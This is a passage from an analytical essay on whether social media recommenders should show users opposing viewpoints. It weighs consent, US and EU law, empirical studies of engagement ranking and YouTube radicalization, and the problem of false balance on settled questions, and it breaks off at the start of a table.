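Nguyen's distinction also weakens the case for counterpoints. Most people's feeds already include some opposing views, so lack of exposure is a smaller problem for counterpoints to fix. Echo chambers may still be common, since a person can read the other side's posts every day and believe none of them. Nguyen doesn't estimate how common they are, and relies heavily on a 2008 study of the American talk-radio host Rush Limbaugh and other conservative media.

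### The case against

The most direct objection is that showing people views they didn't ask for is paternalistic, because it overrides their choices for their own good. Mill's *On Liberty* can be cited in support. It holds that a person's own good is never sufficient reason to compel them, and it defends the freedom to hear an argument without imposing a duty to listen. But Mill thought it acceptable to reason with people and try to persuade them, and a post that a user can scroll past is much closer to persuasion than to compulsion.

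Supporters also reply that every feed steers people. Helberger and colleagues point out that media companies already nudge readers towards certain stories and advertisements, so a feed that leaves out counterpoints still influences its readers. They add that freedom includes having good options as well as being free from interference. They are right that no feed is neutral, but steering users towards advertisements doesn't entitle a company to try to improve their politics.

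A person may also want no politics at all. Politics is a small part of most people's Facebook feeds, and many users go there to see family photographs. Deliberative theorists can answer that voters have some duty to be informed because they affect other people's lives. Even if so, they don't have to inform themselves on Facebook. A designer can avoid much of this problem by replacing some of the political posts a user already gets instead of adding more, so that someone who sees no politics would still see none.

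Replacement doesn't address another complaint, that opposing views burden some users more than others. A married gay user may experience an essay against same-sex marriage as an argument that their family shouldn't exist, and has probably heard it many times already, while for most users it is one more opinion to consider. A rule that gives every user the same quota of opposing views would ignore this difference.

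### Consent in three cases

The strength of these objections depends on how the company introduces the change. One option is a button labelled "show me other viewpoints", which users can press to see them. Helberger and colleagues would class this with tools that prompt people to reflect on their choices, which they find the least troubling kind of nudge. The button respects autonomy almost completely, but it probably reaches the wrong people. Those who press it are likely to be curious already, and a member of one of Nguyen's echo chambers has no reason to trust the views it shows.

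Suppose the company turns counterpoints on for everyone, announces the change and lets users switch them off. Many more people would see counterpoints, but largely because people tend to leave settings alone, which is weak evidence that they agree. Helberger and colleagues accept such defaults if the change is visible. They suggest safeguards such as a way to reset the feed, a choice between ranking methods, a procedure for complaints and occasional prompts for users to review their choices. A default with these safeguards seems defensible, especially on a news site that people visit to be informed. It is harder to defend if the off switch is difficult to find or the setting turns back on after a user has switched it off.

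In the third case, the company changes the ranking without telling anyone. Helberger and colleagues regard hidden manipulation of choices as unethical even when the aim is good. Users can't object to something they don't know about, and others will hold them responsible for choices the company engineered. The anger at a 2014 Facebook study, in which researchers altered the emotional tone of people's feeds, suggests that many users agree. Showing people opposing views in secret might also do harm if they found out later, because distrustful people already expect large technology companies to secretly try to improve their politics.

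Platforms routinely adjust their rankings without telling users, and a strict ban on hidden influence would also prohibit many of those changes. A company could reasonably treat adding opposing views differently from routine changes, since a change meant to alter the political content someone sees is more intrusive than one meant to show fewer repeats. But it can't justify adding opposing views secretly by saying that undisclosed changes are normal.

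### Who may require balance

The Fairness Doctrine, which the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted in 1949, once required radio and television stations to cover controversial public issues and air contrasting views on them, though not to give each side equal time. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in 1969, largely because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one. In 1974 it struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers.

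The FCC abandoned the fairness doctrine in 1987 and removed the last of it from its rules in 2011, though broadcasters must still follow a separate rule on equal opportunities for candidates. The commission had concluded that the doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversial subjects, since a station that avoided a subject was less likely to face a complaint about balance. A platform under a similar duty could comply most easily by showing less politics. The argument that broadcast frequencies are scarce also applies poorly to the internet, where anyone can post, although attention is scarce there.

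In 2021, Florida and Texas imposed a different kind of duty through laws that restricted what large platforms could remove or demote. The Texas law barred platforms from censoring users for their viewpoints (Texas Tribune, 2024). In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court returned both cases to lower courts because those courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. But the majority held that when platforms use their own standards to choose and order posts, they make expressive choices that the First Amendment protects. CCIA, one of the two trade associations that brought the cases, quotes Justice Elena Kagan's statement that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance".

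The ruling makes a legal duty to show counterpoints very unlikely to survive a court challenge in the United States. It also protects a company that decides to show them, since that would be the company's own editorial choice. The Court did not decide whether this protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behavior, without any content standards.

Florida argued that algorithms, not people, run social media feeds. In *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Robert Hinkle of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida replied that people write the standards and build them into the algorithms, so the First Amendment applies to the mixture. He added that a platform mainly devoted to keeping users engaged might face regulation that other speakers would not. He also found a ban on prioritizing posts by or about candidates "literally impossible" to obey as written,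 because every post in a feed has to be above or below another. Atkins (2026) reported in *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial* that Hinkle had sent the case to a bench trial in September. The Texas case returned to its trial court for fact-finding in late 2024, according to Law360's *5th Circuit Remands For Lower Court Review Of Social Media Moderation Law* (2024).

American states have more room to regulate platforms when a law doesn't depend on the content of posts. In October 2026 a federal appeals court let Florida enforce a ban on social media accounts for children under 14 (White, 2026, *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law that targets*, Associated Press). The law covers platforms that combine algorithms with addictive features, and the court thought it was probably content-neutral. A law requiring platforms to show opposing views could hardly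 be content-neutral, since officials would have to read the posts to know whether a company had complied.

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates recommenders more directly, but doesn't require balance either. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main factors behind their recommendations and any options users have to change them. Under Article 34, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their systems pose, including risks to elections, public debate and media pluralism. Article 38 requires those platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone will like.

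These duties have applied to the largest platforms since 2023, and regulators and courts are still working out what they require. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram stay on a feed that doesn't use profiling, after the apps had kept switching people back to one that does. In January 2026 the European Commission widened an investigation of X to cover the risks of its recommender, including the planned move to Grok. Europe also has an older precedent for favoring some content. Its law lets member states require television program guides to display public broadcasters prominently.

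Article 38 gives users the choice of a feed that isn't based on profiling, but American law may not be able to guarantee that choice. Florida's 2021 law also required platforms to let users opt out of algorithmic ranking. A federal appeals court found that provision probably unconstitutional, though the Supreme Court later set the ruling aside. A feed without profiling also isn't necessarily more balanced. In the 2023 Twitter experiment, political opponents wrote a smaller share of the political tweets in the newest-first list than in the ranked feed, so a user who opted out of ranking might see less from the other side.

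## Does balance bring in extreme material?

Critics predict that if a company openly and voluntarily shows its users counterpoints, it will fill their feeds with extremists and cranks. Whether they are right depends on what the other side posts, how the recommender picks from it, and what the critics mean by "extreme".

### Four kinds of "extreme material"

People call material extreme when it is far from the middle, rarely held, false or dangerous. One post can be all four, but each can also occur without the others. Arguments about the British monarchy supply an example of each:

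- An essay calling for the abolition of the monarchy is far from the middle, because it stands at one end of the range of positions people hold. But millions of Britons agree with it, it makes a value judgment rather than a false claim, and it endangers nobody.
- A proposal to keep the monarchy but let voters choose each new monarch from the royal family falls between the two camps. Hardly anyone holds this view, so it is fringe without being extreme.
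- The claim that the King owns every swan in Britain is false, since the Crown claims only unmarked mute swans in open water. Plenty of people believe it, and it does no harm.
- A post giving the time and route of a princess's morning run is true and takes no position on anything, but it could get her killed.

A stance score, such as one on a scale from −1 to +1, shows only how far an item is from the middle. Even if every score is correct, a recommender can't use them to determine whether a view is unpopular or an item is false or dangerous. A company needs polls to find out whether few people hold a view, and fact-checkers to find false items. To find dangerous items, it needs someone to judge what might happen if people see them.

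### The first horn

Philosophers call the two unwelcome options in a dilemma its horns. The first horn here is that unfiltered counterpoints expose people to extreme material. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Balance requires showing people items from the other side.
2. The other side's items, or the ones that get the most engagement, lean towards the extreme.
3. The recommender's selection rule passes this lean on to users.
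4. Seeing these items does harm.

Few people would dispute that balance requires items from the other side. The other premises may hold for some platforms and rules but not for others.

A selection rule can pick extreme counterpoints even from a pool that doesn't lean toward the extreme. The earlier pool of six items had three from the other side, at +0.2, +0.5 and +0.9, and raising the weight on distance brought in the one at +0.9 first. Distance could exceed 1 in that example and relevance couldn't, which might seem to explain the result, so the table divides each distance by 1.4, the farthest any item could be from a user at −0.4. It uses a weight ($\lambda$) of 0.3 on distance.

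| Item | Stance | Relevance | Distance ÷ 1.4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.651 |
| B | −0.3 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.616 |
| C | −0.6 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.603 |
| D | +0.2 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.549 |
| E | +0.5 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.578 |
| F | +0.9 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.629 |

The top three are A, F and B, so the first opposing item to get in is still F, the most extreme one, even though it has the lowest relevance of the six. Raising $\lambda$ further brings in E and then D, the mildest opposing item. D gets in at a $\lambda$ of about 0.46, when opposing items fill all three places.

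A quota does better with this pool because it picks D, the most relevant opposing item. But "relevant" often means "likely to get a reaction", and an infuriating item can get many reactions. If F's predicted relevance rose from 0.50 to 0.70, the quota would pick F instead of D. A company that uses the weighted score builds in a preference for extreme items, whereas a quota favors them only if the relevance predictions do.

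### What the other side posts

Evidence on who writes political posts is limited. Most studies look at the posts that appeared in people's feeds, after users had chosen whom to follow and software had ranked the posts.

The best recent figures come from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), for which several hundred American users captured the first 100 posts in their chronological and algorithmic feeds in the summer of 2023. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 21.5% in the chronological feed. News outlets wrote only 11.3%, compared with 26.7%. An activist can hold moderate views, but a recommender that looks for counterpoints in the algorithmic feed has far fewer news reports to choose from.

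The algorithm also showed Democrats more opposing views, raising the conservative share of the political posts they saw from 5.4% to 9.3%. But it boosted activists from a user's own side more than activists from the other side, which weakens the argument that showing opposing views is what brings in agitators.

Ranking can also change the supply of posts by influencing whom users follow. Gauthier and colleagues randomly moved some users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one for about seven weeks, and these users became more likely to follow conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 28% more posts by conservative activists than those of users who had never switched. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) cites a related audit of X during the 2024 US election. The audit used 120 automated accounts and found that right-leaning accounts benefited most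 from exposure beyond people's existing networks. Many counterpoints would also have to come from outside those networks.

The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) announced results from a collaboration between academics and Meta. Among political news links widely posted on Facebook in 2020 that Meta's fact-checkers had rated false, 97% reached more conservatives than liberals. A rule that gave each side whatever the other was reading would therefore probably have sent more false items to liberals than to conservatives. It wouldn't have sent many to either, because the fact-checkers had rated only a very small proportion of political links false.

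### What engagement ranking picks out

The 2023 Twitter experiment described earlier, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether engagement ranking favors extreme posts as well as angry ones. Readers placed each political tweet on a five-step scale from far left to far right, and the researchers calculated its distance from the center. Tweets in the ranked feed were 0.24 SD farther from the center than tweets in the newest-first list. Readers can mistake an opponent's ordinary opinion for an extreme one, but labels from the language model GPT-4 gave similar results.

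The difference in anger expressed in the political tweets was about three times as large, at 0.75 SD. Twitter's algorithm seems to have selected for anger much more strongly than for extreme positions, so angry tweets that took moderate positions could also rank very well.

Ranking tweets by what users say they want to see reduced hostility, but largely by removing opponents' tweets. Tweets attacking the user's own side became rarer, while tweets attacking the other side stayed about as common, which suggests that users minded hostility mainly when it was aimed at their own side.

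This doesn't prove that people would reject civil opponents. Each user had only about twenty tweets to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked roughly half of them, so few may have come from civil opponents. A variant that broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile one showed far fewer hostile tweets, without increasing the share from the user's own side.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* reports experiments that separated engagement from supply by giving people a fixed mix of ten news articles about the same event, two from each of five political positions. In the first experiment, with 432 people, those at either end of the political spectrum said they would like or share about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

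In the second, with 1,534 people, the lists changed as people used them. One version counted only clicks and showed everyone the same order. The other weighted likes and shares very heavily and kept separate lists for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning users. The table gives the average position of each kind of article, from 1 (top) to 10 (bottom), and leaves out the centrists' list.

| List | Extreme left | Moderate left | Center | Moderate right | Extreme right |
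|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, clicks only | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Left-leaning users, likes and shares rewarded | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Right-leaning users, likes and shares rewarded | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Rewarding likes and shares pushed extreme articles up the lists of users who already leaned the same way. Among articles from the opposing side, moderate ones ranked above extreme ones. A quota that gave left-leaning users the highest-ranked right-leaning article on their own lists would therefore tend to pick a moderate one, while a quota that gave them the article right-leaning users had pushed to the top of their lists would tend to pick an extreme one. Right-leaning users would tend to get a moderate left-leaning article with either quota.

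A company can therefore use a quota and engagement data without sending people the other side's most extreme material, as long as it counts the reactions of the people who will receive the opposing articles. The evidence for this is limited because the gaps are small and each list had only ten articles. "Extreme" was also a broad category that included outlets a rating site had graded "left" or "right" as well as "far left" or "far right".

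### Facebook without engagement ranking

A company could also stop ranking by engagement. During the 2020 US election, researchers replaced the usual feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. The Center for Social Media and Politics announcement gives these figures, with each change relative to the usual feed:

| Content | Share of Facebook feed | Change on Facebook | Share of Instagram feed | Change on Instagram |
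|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources from 2.6% to about 4.4%. People also saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The chronological feed was more moderate and more polite but less reliable, so whether the experiment counts as a success could depend on whether the concern is extreme positions or falsehoods.

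The usual ranking had evidently been limiting how much people saw from untrustworthy sources, and a rule that drew counterpoints from unranked posts would lose that protection. The ranking may also have been mixing the two sides a little. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Solomon Messing cites a finding from the supplement to the chronological-feed paper that people saw less political content from like-minded sources in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

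The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues comes closer to testing balance itself. They reduced the like-minded content shown to 23,377 Facebook users, who then saw more from the other side and less uncivil language. If opposing posts had been much nastier than the posts they replaced, incivility should have risen. Some of the replacements probably came from sources that leaned neither way, so the result is weaker evidence about opposing posts alone. Still, it is the best evidence that a platform can reduce one-sidedness without making people's feeds nastier.

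These results describe Facebook in 2020. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) documents later changes that made news less visible, so the same experiments might well give different figures now.

### Bots and people on YouTube

The fear that recommendations lead people to extremists is mostly about YouTube. Researchers have tested whether this happens using sock puppets, automated browsers that pose as viewers. Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer*, trained 100,000 of these bots on 100 videos each, drawn from one of five political groups. The bots then followed YouTube's "up next" suggestions for twenty steps. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average position of the left-wing videos that left-wing bots were shown moved from −0.80 to −0.86. The average for right-wing videos shown to right-wing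 bots moved from +0.78 to +0.83. The three groups in between didn't drift.

These shifts are smaller than the paper's title suggests. Haroon and colleagues also judged a video's position by whether the people who tweeted it followed well-known liberals or conservatives, so the drift means that later videos had slightly more one-sided audiences. Their content may or may not have been more radical. The share of right-wing videos changed more, from a fifth of the starting videos for right-wing bots to about 27% of what those bots saw at the twentieth step.

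Studies of real viewers reach different results. Haroon and colleagues summarize one that followed the browsing of 915 people. About 9% of them had watched a video from an extreme channel, but fewer than 1% of the recommendations they followed led to such a video. In another study, of more than 300,000 people, roughly 40% of views of extreme videos came from YouTube's homepage or its video recommendations. Much of the rest seems to come from subscriptions and links on other websites, which suggests that many viewers of these channels were already sympathetic.

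### The amplification paradox

In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) use a simulation to offer an explanation for why, if the algorithm favors extreme videos, its recommendations don't account for more of the viewing. They call this the amplification paradox. Their model has 600 users, spread from left to right, and 600 items on five topics from far left to far right. The far-left and far-right topics have 75 items each and appeal strongly to only a few users. The recommender finds the ten users whose histories are most like a given user's and suggests what those ten have watched.

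In the first simulation, users clicked on recommendations at random, as a bot might. Those who started with one far-right video saw the far-right share of their recommendations rise from about 13% to 17% over twenty steps. The starting share was close to the far-right share of the catalog, which was 12.5%. The rise probably happened because a random click on a niche item makes a user resemble that item's few devoted viewers, so the recommender suggests more of what those viewers watched.

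In the second simulation, users were more likely to choose items that suited them. Those who started in the center rarely saw or chose extreme items. Even users who started on the far right chose far-right items no more often than if they had picked freely from the whole catalog. So a bot can find a path to extreme videos that very few real people would follow.

The simulation uses one set of made-up preferences, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare it to an existence proof because it shows that both kinds of finding can be true together. They also stress that the effect comes from how niche the items are, not from their politics, so videos about Japanese carpentry could show the same effect. The model covers fringe material, in the sense used earlier, and offers little evidence about popular material that is far from the middle.

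This evidence is also much less reassuring about counterpoints than about ordinary feeds. The simulated users avoid extreme items because they follow their preferences and the recommender learns from them. A rule for showing counterpoints is meant to override those preferences, which makes its selections more like the bot's. In a feed, people also see a post before they decide whether to engage with it. The studies of real viewers show that engagement-driven recommendations rarely lead people to extreme channels they don't want, but a company that adds counterpoints would be changing the reliance on engagement that produced this result.

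### The newest YouTube audit

*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026), an audit released in November 2026, examined YouTube recommendations from France's 2022 presidential campaign. The French researchers sent bots with no viewing history to YouTube's French news section more than 12,000 times. On each visit, the bot watched a random video and then let autoplay choose the next four. The bots collected 1.31 million recommendations.

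Among politicians and other figures with a clear party affiliation, the far left received 444,116 recommendations and the far right 150,927. The moderate left, the center and the moderate right together received 1,415. The imbalance was there from the first step and grew only slightly, so the recommendations did not form a "rabbit hole" that draws people in gradually.

However, the paper's counts are inconsistent. Figeac and colleagues class these creators as native to YouTube, a group whose recommendations rose from about 51,000 at the first step to 65,000 at the fifth. The group's total over the five steps is roughly 290,000, about half of what the paper reports for the far left and far right alone. Moderates were plainly scarce, but the exact size of the imbalance is unclear.

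Moderates may have been scarce because they weren't making many videos. Figeac and colleagues labelled only five channels as moderate left and two as center, and they acknowledge that their design can't show whether YouTube amplified the extremes or just reflected what was available. Television channels still received more recommendations than any other kind of source. The most prominent far-left figure, Jean-Luc Mélenchon, won about 22% of the vote in the first round of that election, so his politics weren't fringe, and a feed that left them out would have given a poor picture of French opinion.

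If moderates do post very little, no selection rule can find moderate counterpoints, so someone would have to produce more of them. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulated feeds with only a few positions available and found that offering neutral content reduced both polarization and radicalization. That result depends on the simulation's rules for how opinions change.

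Even the recent papers describe fairly old recommenders. The French recommendations date from 2022, and Gauthier and colleagues captured the X feeds in 2023, before X built Grok into its ranking.

### Who sees it, and what harm it does

The harm from extreme material depends on who sees it. Many people who now watch extreme channels already like them. Recommending the same material as a counterpoint would show it to people on the other side. They are the least likely to join the cause, but the material might convince them that all their opponents are extreme.

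In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later, and obtained their YouTube histories for the time between. The survey asked whether people would support groups that broke the law or used violence for their cause, which is close to the "dangerous" sense of extreme. Among those with enough viewing data, 52 people had become markedly more willing to support such groups, and 286 had stayed about the same.

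The 52 watched videos with 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance. The channels especially popular with them produced videos with 39.8% more anger than the other group's favorites. Chandio and Nithyanand also found that what channels produced generally drove what people watched more than the reverse, although for anger the influence went both ways among the 52. This gives some support to critics who worry about what channels produce.

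But the 52 people saw less anger and grievance as the year went on, the opposite of what we would expect from gradual escalation. Some of them may not have changed their views at all, because the researchers asked each person about two issues and kept whichever score had risen more. Survey answers vary by chance, so picking the larger of two changes would produce an average rise even if nobody's views had moved. The researchers also can't tell from this study whether angry videos changed people or people who were changing sought out angry videos.

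These videos were also not counterpoints that a company had chosen to show people. Harm to someone who watches hours of a favorite angry channel is weak evidence of harm to someone who scrolls past one furious post from an opponent each day, because their situations are very different.

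## Settled questions and who decides that there is no other side

The second problem is that keeping fringe or false counterpoints out of people's feeds requires someone to judge which questions still have another side. People rarely object when a company decides that the Earth is round, but they do when it gets a harder question wrong or when they suspect that politics influenced the decision.

A question is settled when no serious competing answer remains, and it stays settled however many people reject the answer. If half a country came to believe that the Earth is flat, the Earth's shape would become a public controversy, but it would still be a settled question. Xin (2026), in *Not up for debate*, calls such questions epistemically settled but socially unsettled.

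A single topic can also contain both settled and open questions. Scientists have settled whether human activity is warming the climate, but not exactly how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, and no measurement can settle who should pay to prevent it. A recommender that labels articles only by topic would put all three questions under "climate". If the company then marked that topic as settled, it would hide legitimate arguments about taxes along with essays that call climate change a hoax.

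### Tests for a settled question

The simplest way to test whether a question is settled is to count experts. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) cites several counts in which about 97% of climate papers or climate scientists supported the view that humans are causing global warming. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* (Terzian, 2025) cites a later count of 99.9%. But a count depends on who qualifies as an expert, and on most questions nobody has counted the experts. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the experts mostly rely on each other or on the same review article, because fewer of them may have checked the answer against separate data.

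Philosophers of education have a different test, because teachers also have to decide which questions to present as open. In 1981 Robert Dearden proposed what is now called the epistemic criterion, under which a matter is controversial only if people can hold contrary views on it without being unreasonable. Disagreement alone is not enough, so a few Holocaust deniers do not make the Holocaust controversial. Michael Hand defended this criterion in 2008 and answered its critics in *Revisited* (2026). The criterion has the advantage of covering moral questions. Because the arguments for slavery fail, a teacher can teach that it was wrong without polling experts. However, someone has to assess the arguments, and people who disagree about a question often disagree about which arguments are reasonable.

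In his 1986 book on coverage of the Vietnam War, the historian of journalism Daniel Hallin described how reporters decide whether a question has another side. He divides political discussion into three spheres. In the sphere of consensus, journalists assume that everyone agrees. In the sphere of legitimate controversy, they report both sides and try to stay neutral. They ignore or dismiss views in the sphere of deviance. The boundaries move as opinion moves, so a view can go from deviance to legitimate controversy without new evidence. Hallin's spheres explain what journalists treat as settled, but a company can't use them to determine whether the journalists are right.

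The BBC and Wikipedia both aim for due weight, or space in proportion to a position's support among reliable sources, but they apply the idea differently. The BBC's guidelines, which Terzian quotes, call for "due weight to events, opinion and main strands of argument". In 2018 the BBC told its staff that impartial coverage didn't have to include outright deniers of climate change, any more than sports coverage needs someone to deny Saturday's score. "The referee has spoken," it wrote, according to Al Jazeera Journalism Review's *'Both sides' journalism does not always show us the truth*. The same article quotes David Jordan, the BBC's director of editorial policy, who said that flat-earthers would get less space than other people but that the BBC would need to address the belief more if many people held it. Jordan's position makes the weight depend partly on the audience's opinions, although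 addressing a belief can mean explaining why it's wrong.

Wikipedia's editors give each view space according to its prominence in reliable published sources, not its popularity with the public, and they leave the views of tiny minorities out of general articles. The article on the Earth doesn't offer flatness as an alternative, but a separate article describes flat-Earth beliefs at length. A recommender could do the same by never picking a flat-Earth video as a counterpoint while still letting people search for one. It would then need a list of reliable sources, which a company would probably write in private rather than debate in public as Wikipedia's volunteers do.

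Due weight is hardest to apply in party politics. During the 2019 British election campaign, the Conservatives claimed to be building 40 new hospitals, which public documents contradicted. According to a study Terzian describes, the BBC said on its fact-checking page that the claim was wrong, but its main television bulletin just balanced the prime minister's statement with a rebuttal from the leader of the opposition. The BBC may have left the question open on television for fear of looking biased.

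### The arithmetic of balance

The table divides twenty places in a feed between a scientific majority and its dissenters.

| Rule | Majority's places | Dissenters' places | Dissenting items per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal balance | 10 | 10 | 500 |
| In proportion, 97% agreement | 19.4 | 0.6 | 30 |
| In proportion, 99.9% agreement | 19.98 | 0.02 | 1 |

When 97% of experts agree, splitting a list equally between the two sides gives dissenters about 17 times their share of expert opinion. This is false balance, which means presenting two positions as comparably supported when they are not. Proportional balance would give dissenters less than one place in a list of 20, but a recommender could achieve it over time by including one dissenting item in three of every five lists. Someone who read one list a week would then see about 31 dissenting items a year, or about one a year if 99.9% of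 experts agreed.

Even proportional shares may be too generous or too strict, because a head count doesn't measure the strength of the evidence. The 3% may deserve no places if they have no good arguments, or far more than 3% if they have found a real flaw in the majority's data.

### What false balance does to readers

Several experiments have tested whether balance misleads people about what experts think. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read news articles with claims for and against a supposed link between vaccines and autism, only claims against it, only claims for it, or unrelated information. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided.

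These readers had no other information about how many experts held each view. Koehler tested whether balance still misleads people who have the exact numbers. In three experiments, Americans recruited online estimated the overall review scores of ten unnamed films, five that critics had largely praised and five on which critics were divided. Everyone saw how many reviews of each film were positive, mixed and negative. The balance group also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative.

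The excerpts made people slightly worse at telling the good films from the mediocre ones, by 0.29 SD in the first experiment and 0.35 SD in the second. In the third, Koehler had people rate every excerpt to make sure they read it, and the effect grew to 0.59 SD. On the 100-point scale, people who saw only the numbers put the good films about 35 points above the mediocre ones, compared with 30.5 points in the balance group. The excerpts had a larger effect, roughly 1.1 SD, on how much the critics seemed to agree.

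A fourth experiment used real answers from a panel of leading American economists. Each of the 393 participants saw one of these four statements, shortened here, with the panel's percentages. Half also read a comment from an economist on each side.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times makes consumers better off | 86% | 10% | 4% |
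| Automation is a central reason for stagnant wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

The comments made the economists seem less united on the first two statements and had little effect on the others. People who read the comments were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough on the first two statements to guide government policy. Showing the percentages before or after the comments made no difference to how much people thought the economists agreed.

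This is good evidence that numbers alone don't fully cancel the effect of balance, but the experiments covered films and economics, on which most participants had no strong opinions. Koehler also mainly asked participants what they thought the experts believed. Someone who already rejects climate science might ignore a balanced article. The earlier studies Koehler reviews had mixed results. In one, quoting a disagreeing expert had no reliable effect, and in another, disagreement between two articles made readers more certain about one of the issues.

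A plain statement of where the evidence lies seems to work better than a table. In three experiments on climate change by Imundo and the psychologist David Rapp, contrarian views lowered people's estimates of expert agreement even when a consensus view accompanied them, whether or not the contrarian was an expert. But people who then read a statement about the weight of the evidence showed no such drop, and some of their estimates and beliefs rose. "If you can remind people about the consensus view, they take that up," Rapp said in SESP Magazine's *‘Both’ Sides Now* (2022).

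The two sets of results probably answer different questions, though they look contradictory. Koehler compared people who saw the numbers and the comments with people who saw only the numbers. Imundo and Rapp's result suggests that a reminder of the consensus can more than offset the contrarian view's effect. Both could be true if the reminder raises people's estimates much more than the contrarian view lowers them. A company that shows dissenting items on a settled question should therefore attach a reminder of the consensus to each one, though leaving the items out might work even better.

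### Is a platform itself evidence?

In *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position* (2019), the philosopher Neil Levy explains why rebutting a bad argument may not undo the harm of airing it. He distinguishes first-order evidence, which bears directly on a claim, from higher-order evidence, which bears on how reliably someone has judged it. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill, and one calculates that each owes £34 while the other gets £36. Their disagreement gives both a reason to check their arithmetic, even though neither has learned anything new about the prices.

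An invitation to speak at a university or write for a newspaper is higher-order evidence too, because it suggests that someone competent thought the speaker worth hearing. If the speaker's view is false, this evidence is misleading, and a good rebuttal doesn't remove it. An opponent can show, for example, that the speaker's claims about the climate are wrong, but the invitation still suggests that the university thought the speaker worth hearing. Levy concludes that this is sometimes a good enough reason to refuse someone a platform.

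Terzian extends the argument to balanced journalism. In 2018 BBC Radio Cambridgeshire planned a debate on "Is climate change real?" between Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, and a climate change denier. Read refused to take part, and the station found a replacement. Terzian argues that the broadcast misled listeners by suggesting that the denier was credible and that the evidence was divided. He puts most of the blame on the BBC, because listeners who decided to keep an open mind were reasoning sensibly from what it had given them.

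Levy thinks that people who post on YouTube gain no credibility from it because they selected themselves, while a film on Netflix gains a little because Netflix selected it. A recommended video falls somewhere between these cases, so it's less clear what a recommendation signals. Users who know that software picks videos by predicting their clicks have little reason to trust a video more because it was recommended. But if the company labels a video "another viewpoint", it tells them that the question has more than one reasonable answer. A counterpoint feature could therefore mislead people about a settled question more than an ordinary feed showing the same video would.

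The most serious reply to Levy is that exclusion also sends signals. Peters and Nottelmann (2021) argue in *Weighing the costs* that when a university turns away dissenters, outsiders have reason to suspect that its consensus has never faced proper criticism. They also doubt that people can reliably tell which controversial views are false. In a study they cite of 1,111 people, those who were good at mathematics were 45% more likely to solve a problem correctly when the answer suited their politics. Those who decide what is settled are presumably prone to the same bias. Levy accepts that exclusion can make a speaker look like a persecuted truth-teller, and thinks the stronger signal may differ from issue to issue.

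In *The Epistemology of No Platforming*, Veber (2021) thinks that hosts can easily cancel the signal an invitation sends by explaining why they invited someone. In 2002, for example, students at MIT hosted Gene Ray, who believed he was the wisest man on Earth, and anyone who looks up his "Time Cube" theory soon learns that the invitation was a prank. Like Mill, Veber thinks that bad arguments can teach people something. Flat-earthers point out that sailors can see some lighthouses from farther away than the Earth's curvature seems to allow, and explaining why this argument fails requires some geometry and an understanding of how air bends light.

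The experiments count a little against both Levy and Veber. Koehler told participants exactly how he had chosen the two comments, one from each side, and the comments still misled them, so an explanation doesn't always cancel the signal. But Imundo and Rapp repaired the damage with a short statement, which suggests it is easier to undo than Levy thinks.

Peters and Nottelmann's reply applies more strongly to universities than to recommenders, because people hear about a canceled lecture but rarely notice that a recommender picked one video over another. Peters and Nottelmann set aside typical flat-earthers and climate change deniers as cases where exclusion is hardly controversial. But their worry about distrust would return if users discovered that a company had been secretly hiding one side.

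### Hard cases

The tests agree on easy questions and come apart on harder ones. The table applies four of them, using Wikipedia's version of due weight.

| Question | Expert agreement | Epistemic criterion | Hallin's spheres | Due weight |
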